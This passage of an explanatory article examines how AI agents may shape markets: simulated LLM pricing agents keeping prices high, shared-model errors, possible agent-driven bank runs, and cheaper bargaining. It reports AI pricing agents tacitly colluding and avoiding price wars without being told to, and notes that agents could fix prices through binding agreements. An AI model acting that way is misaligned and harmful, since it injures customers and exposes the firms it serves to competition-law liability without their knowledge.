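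This is awkward for a firm that wants to obey competition law, because a lawyer reading the first prompt would find nothing about cooperating with rivals. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then reset the simulation to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with one of these warnings, erased its other notes and let it set a price. Agents given a warning charged substantially more. These warnings are therefore one cause of the high prices, but they may not be the main one because they were so rare. The agents also tended to answer a rival's price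 cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds.

The result has held up with newer models. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort also kept prices above the competitive level. Lu and colleagues' untrained GPT-4o did the same, and its prices also fell when the prompt mentioned undercutting. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to produce divided the market among themselves. All of these markets are simulations. Fish and colleagues say that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and other airlines have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but that doesn't show that the tools collude.

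Customers can't count on more capable pricing agents to compete harder. Reasoning made models less cooperative in Li and Shirado's game but didn't stop GPT-5.2 from keeping prices high. A selfish agent that plans well would behave both ways, because restraint earns nothing in a single round but can earn more over 300 rounds. Human managers show a similar pattern. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while less skilled managers favoured undercutting.

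Hadfield and Koh add that the company selling the agents could profit from collusion, because firms would pay more for an agent that is good at keeping prices high. They also describe a "race to the bottom" in bargaining. Suppose a sale would create a gain of 40 dollars for a buyer and a seller to divide. A tough agent that insists on 30 does well against a soft one that will settle for 10. If the buyer and the seller both choose tough agents, their demands total 60 dollars and there is no sale.

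### Many customers of one model

Agents that run on the same model can also cause trouble without reacting to one another. Suppose 10,000 savers hold the same fund, and each saver's agent has a 10 per cent chance of misreading a piece of news and selling. If the agents make their mistakes independently, about 1,000 will sell, and the number will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. But if they share a model that gives every agent the same reading of the news, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody sells and a 10 per cent chance that all 10,000 do. The shared model therefore exposes the fund to a mass sale without changing any one saver's risk of a mistake.

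The same applies to attitudes to risk, which differ several-fold between models in Buchanan and Foster's tests. If most savers moved to an agent with a cautious default, they would sell risky shares and buy safer assets, and prices would move even though no saver had become more cautious. An update to the model could reverse the movement. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents' mistakes leave market prices sound only if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Agents that share a default err in the same direction, so their mistakes are not independent.

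Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags* (2026), he warned that traders using a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, but said generative AI wasn't yet widely used for autonomous trading.

Copies of one model don't always act alike, however. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated investors deciding whether to take their money out of a fund. A weak enough fund would fail whatever they did, and a strong enough one would survive even if everyone left. In between, it was sensible for each investor to do what the others did.

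The researchers first used *Q-learning* agents, simple programs that learn by trial and error. They all left, even when the fund was strong. An agent that stayed in a failed fund got nothing, so it learned from failures during training to leave, and then had no chance to learn that staying was usually better. Language models never left a strong fund. When the fund's strength was in the middle range, though, identical models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do, and some stayed while others left. When the researchers gave each model slightly different private information about the fund, their beliefs became more alike and they acted together. Using the same model for every agent therefore doesn't guarantee a mass exit or make the group's behaviour predictable.

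### The "agentic run" on bank deposits

The best-known scenario of this kind involves household savings. In September 2026, Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that AI assistants might automatically move people's cash to whichever account pays the most interest. This has not happened, and La Nación, which calls it an "agentic run", presents it only as a scenario.

Households have a real incentive to move their money. La Nación reports that US checking accounts pay 0.1 per cent a year on average, while some online banks pay up to 5 per cent. On 10,000 dollars, that is the difference between earning 10 dollars a year and earning up to 500. Banks use the low-interest deposits to fund loans, so they would lose money if every household moved. These agents wouldn't have to make any mistake to cause that loss, unlike the savers who misread the news.

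The harm from this would depend on how quickly the money left. Suppose a bank owes depositors 100 million dollars and holds 10 million in cash and 90 million in loans, which it can sell quickly for only 80 per cent of their value. If depositors withdraw a million a month, the bank can raise its interest rate to keep the rest. If agents withdraw everything in one day, it can raise only 82 million, and it fails even though its borrowers would have repaid. Barr's version of the warning is more worrying in this respect, because he suggested that agents might also react to signs of financial strain, which would give an agent that saw others withdrawing good reason to withdraw quickly too.

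Technical hurdles and depositors' inertia stand in the way of a bank run by AI agents, according to *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026). Banks are also blocking agents. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said that they don't let outside agents log in to customers' accounts, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Schwab reported blocking attempts to move client money 10 to 20 times a week, too few to amount to a run. These blocks make a sudden outflow less likely, but they also protect the profits banks make from customers who never compare rates.

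### Cheaper searching and bargaining

Those profits may not deserve protection. Peyman Shahidi and four colleagues make the case for agents in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025). The title refers to Ronald Coase, the economist who argued that firms exist because finding partners and agreeing terms in a market is costly. According to La Nación, Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents drastically reduce the costs of searching, bargaining and completing a deal. They expect profits to shrink most where firms exploit customers' biases, as with phone contracts that make money from people who misjudge how much they will use.

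Suppose a driver's insurer charges 900 dollars and a rival would charge 800, but comparing and switching would take an afternoon she values at 150 dollars. She stays, and her insurer could raise its price by almost 50 dollars before she left. If an agent can do the work for one dollar, the insurer can charge only about a dollar more than its rival without losing her. Drivers who don't use an agent may also benefit if the insurer has to offer everyone the same price.

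Quicker and easier bargaining also makes small deals worthwhile. Two neighbours won't spend an hour haggling over a used lamp for a combined gain of only ten dollars, but their agents could agree on a price in seconds.

Easy bargaining could even solve the public goods game. Li and Shirado's players couldn't talk or make agreements. If they could sign a binding contract under which each gives only if all four do, each would get 200 points, and a selfish agent would sign. One of them might still refuse, hoping the other three would go ahead without it. Those three would get 150 points each, which is better than the 100 they would get if nobody gave, and the holdout would get 250. Hadfield and Koh also describe agents that read one another's source code before they act. In theory, this can make cooperation a stable outcome even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. But agents that can easily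 reach binding agreements could also use them to fix prices.

People moved large sums in search of better rates before AI agents could do it for them. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* reports that by 2017 users of Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money-market fund, had shifted 268 billion dollars of idle cash into it. Whether agents will do the same across the economy depends partly on how well they search, and most buyer agents in the Magentic Marketplace simulation took the first offer they received. However, Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical result by Dai and Koh that agents' mistakes can push prices down so far that customers gain overall.

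Firms will also resist agents. Shahidi and colleagues expect them to obscure prices and design product information to influence agents. According to National Law Review, Amazon blocks Meta's Muse assistant, and Delta and Yelp have taken similar steps.

### Measuring which effect is larger

In the pricing experiments, customers' sensitivity to price never changes, but shopping agents would presumably increase it. The next table uses the same demand formula to show what happens if customers become twice as sensitive to price differences.

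| | Original customers | Twice as sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| Price with the highest joint profit | 1.93 | 1.86 |
| Each seller's profit at that joint price | 34 | 37 |
| Most a seller can make in one round by undercutting it | 41 | 52 |
| Each seller's profit at the competitive price | 22 | 12 |

Shopping agents lower the price by 0.22 if sellers compete, but by only 0.07 if the sellers' agents keep to the joint price. They make undercutting more tempting but a price war more damaging, so we can't tell from the formula alone which outcome to expect. Running the experiment of Fish and colleagues with AI agents as buyers too could show which occurs. Prices near 1.25 would support Shahidi and colleagues, while prices near 1.86 would mean that the sellers' agents had kept most of the gain.

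In a fair test using the public goods game, researchers would tell current models to maximise their principals' points, tell them that the game will continue, and let some groups make binding agreements. If those groups earned close to the maximum and the others didn't, the others' lower earnings would be due more to the lack of binding agreements than to the agents' selfishness.

Bank deposits may provide evidence from a real market. Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November 2026, let customers use agents at their own risk, while its three rivals keep agents out. If Wells Fargo has to pay depositors more than the others, and withdrawals stay spread out over time, agents are reducing the profits banks make from customers who leave their money where it is, without causing a run. If customers with the same assistant tend to withdraw on the same day, the danger of a run is greater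 than one might infer from the small sums at first. The comparison would be rough, because the banks differ in other ways and customers who use agents probably watch interest rates more closely anyway.
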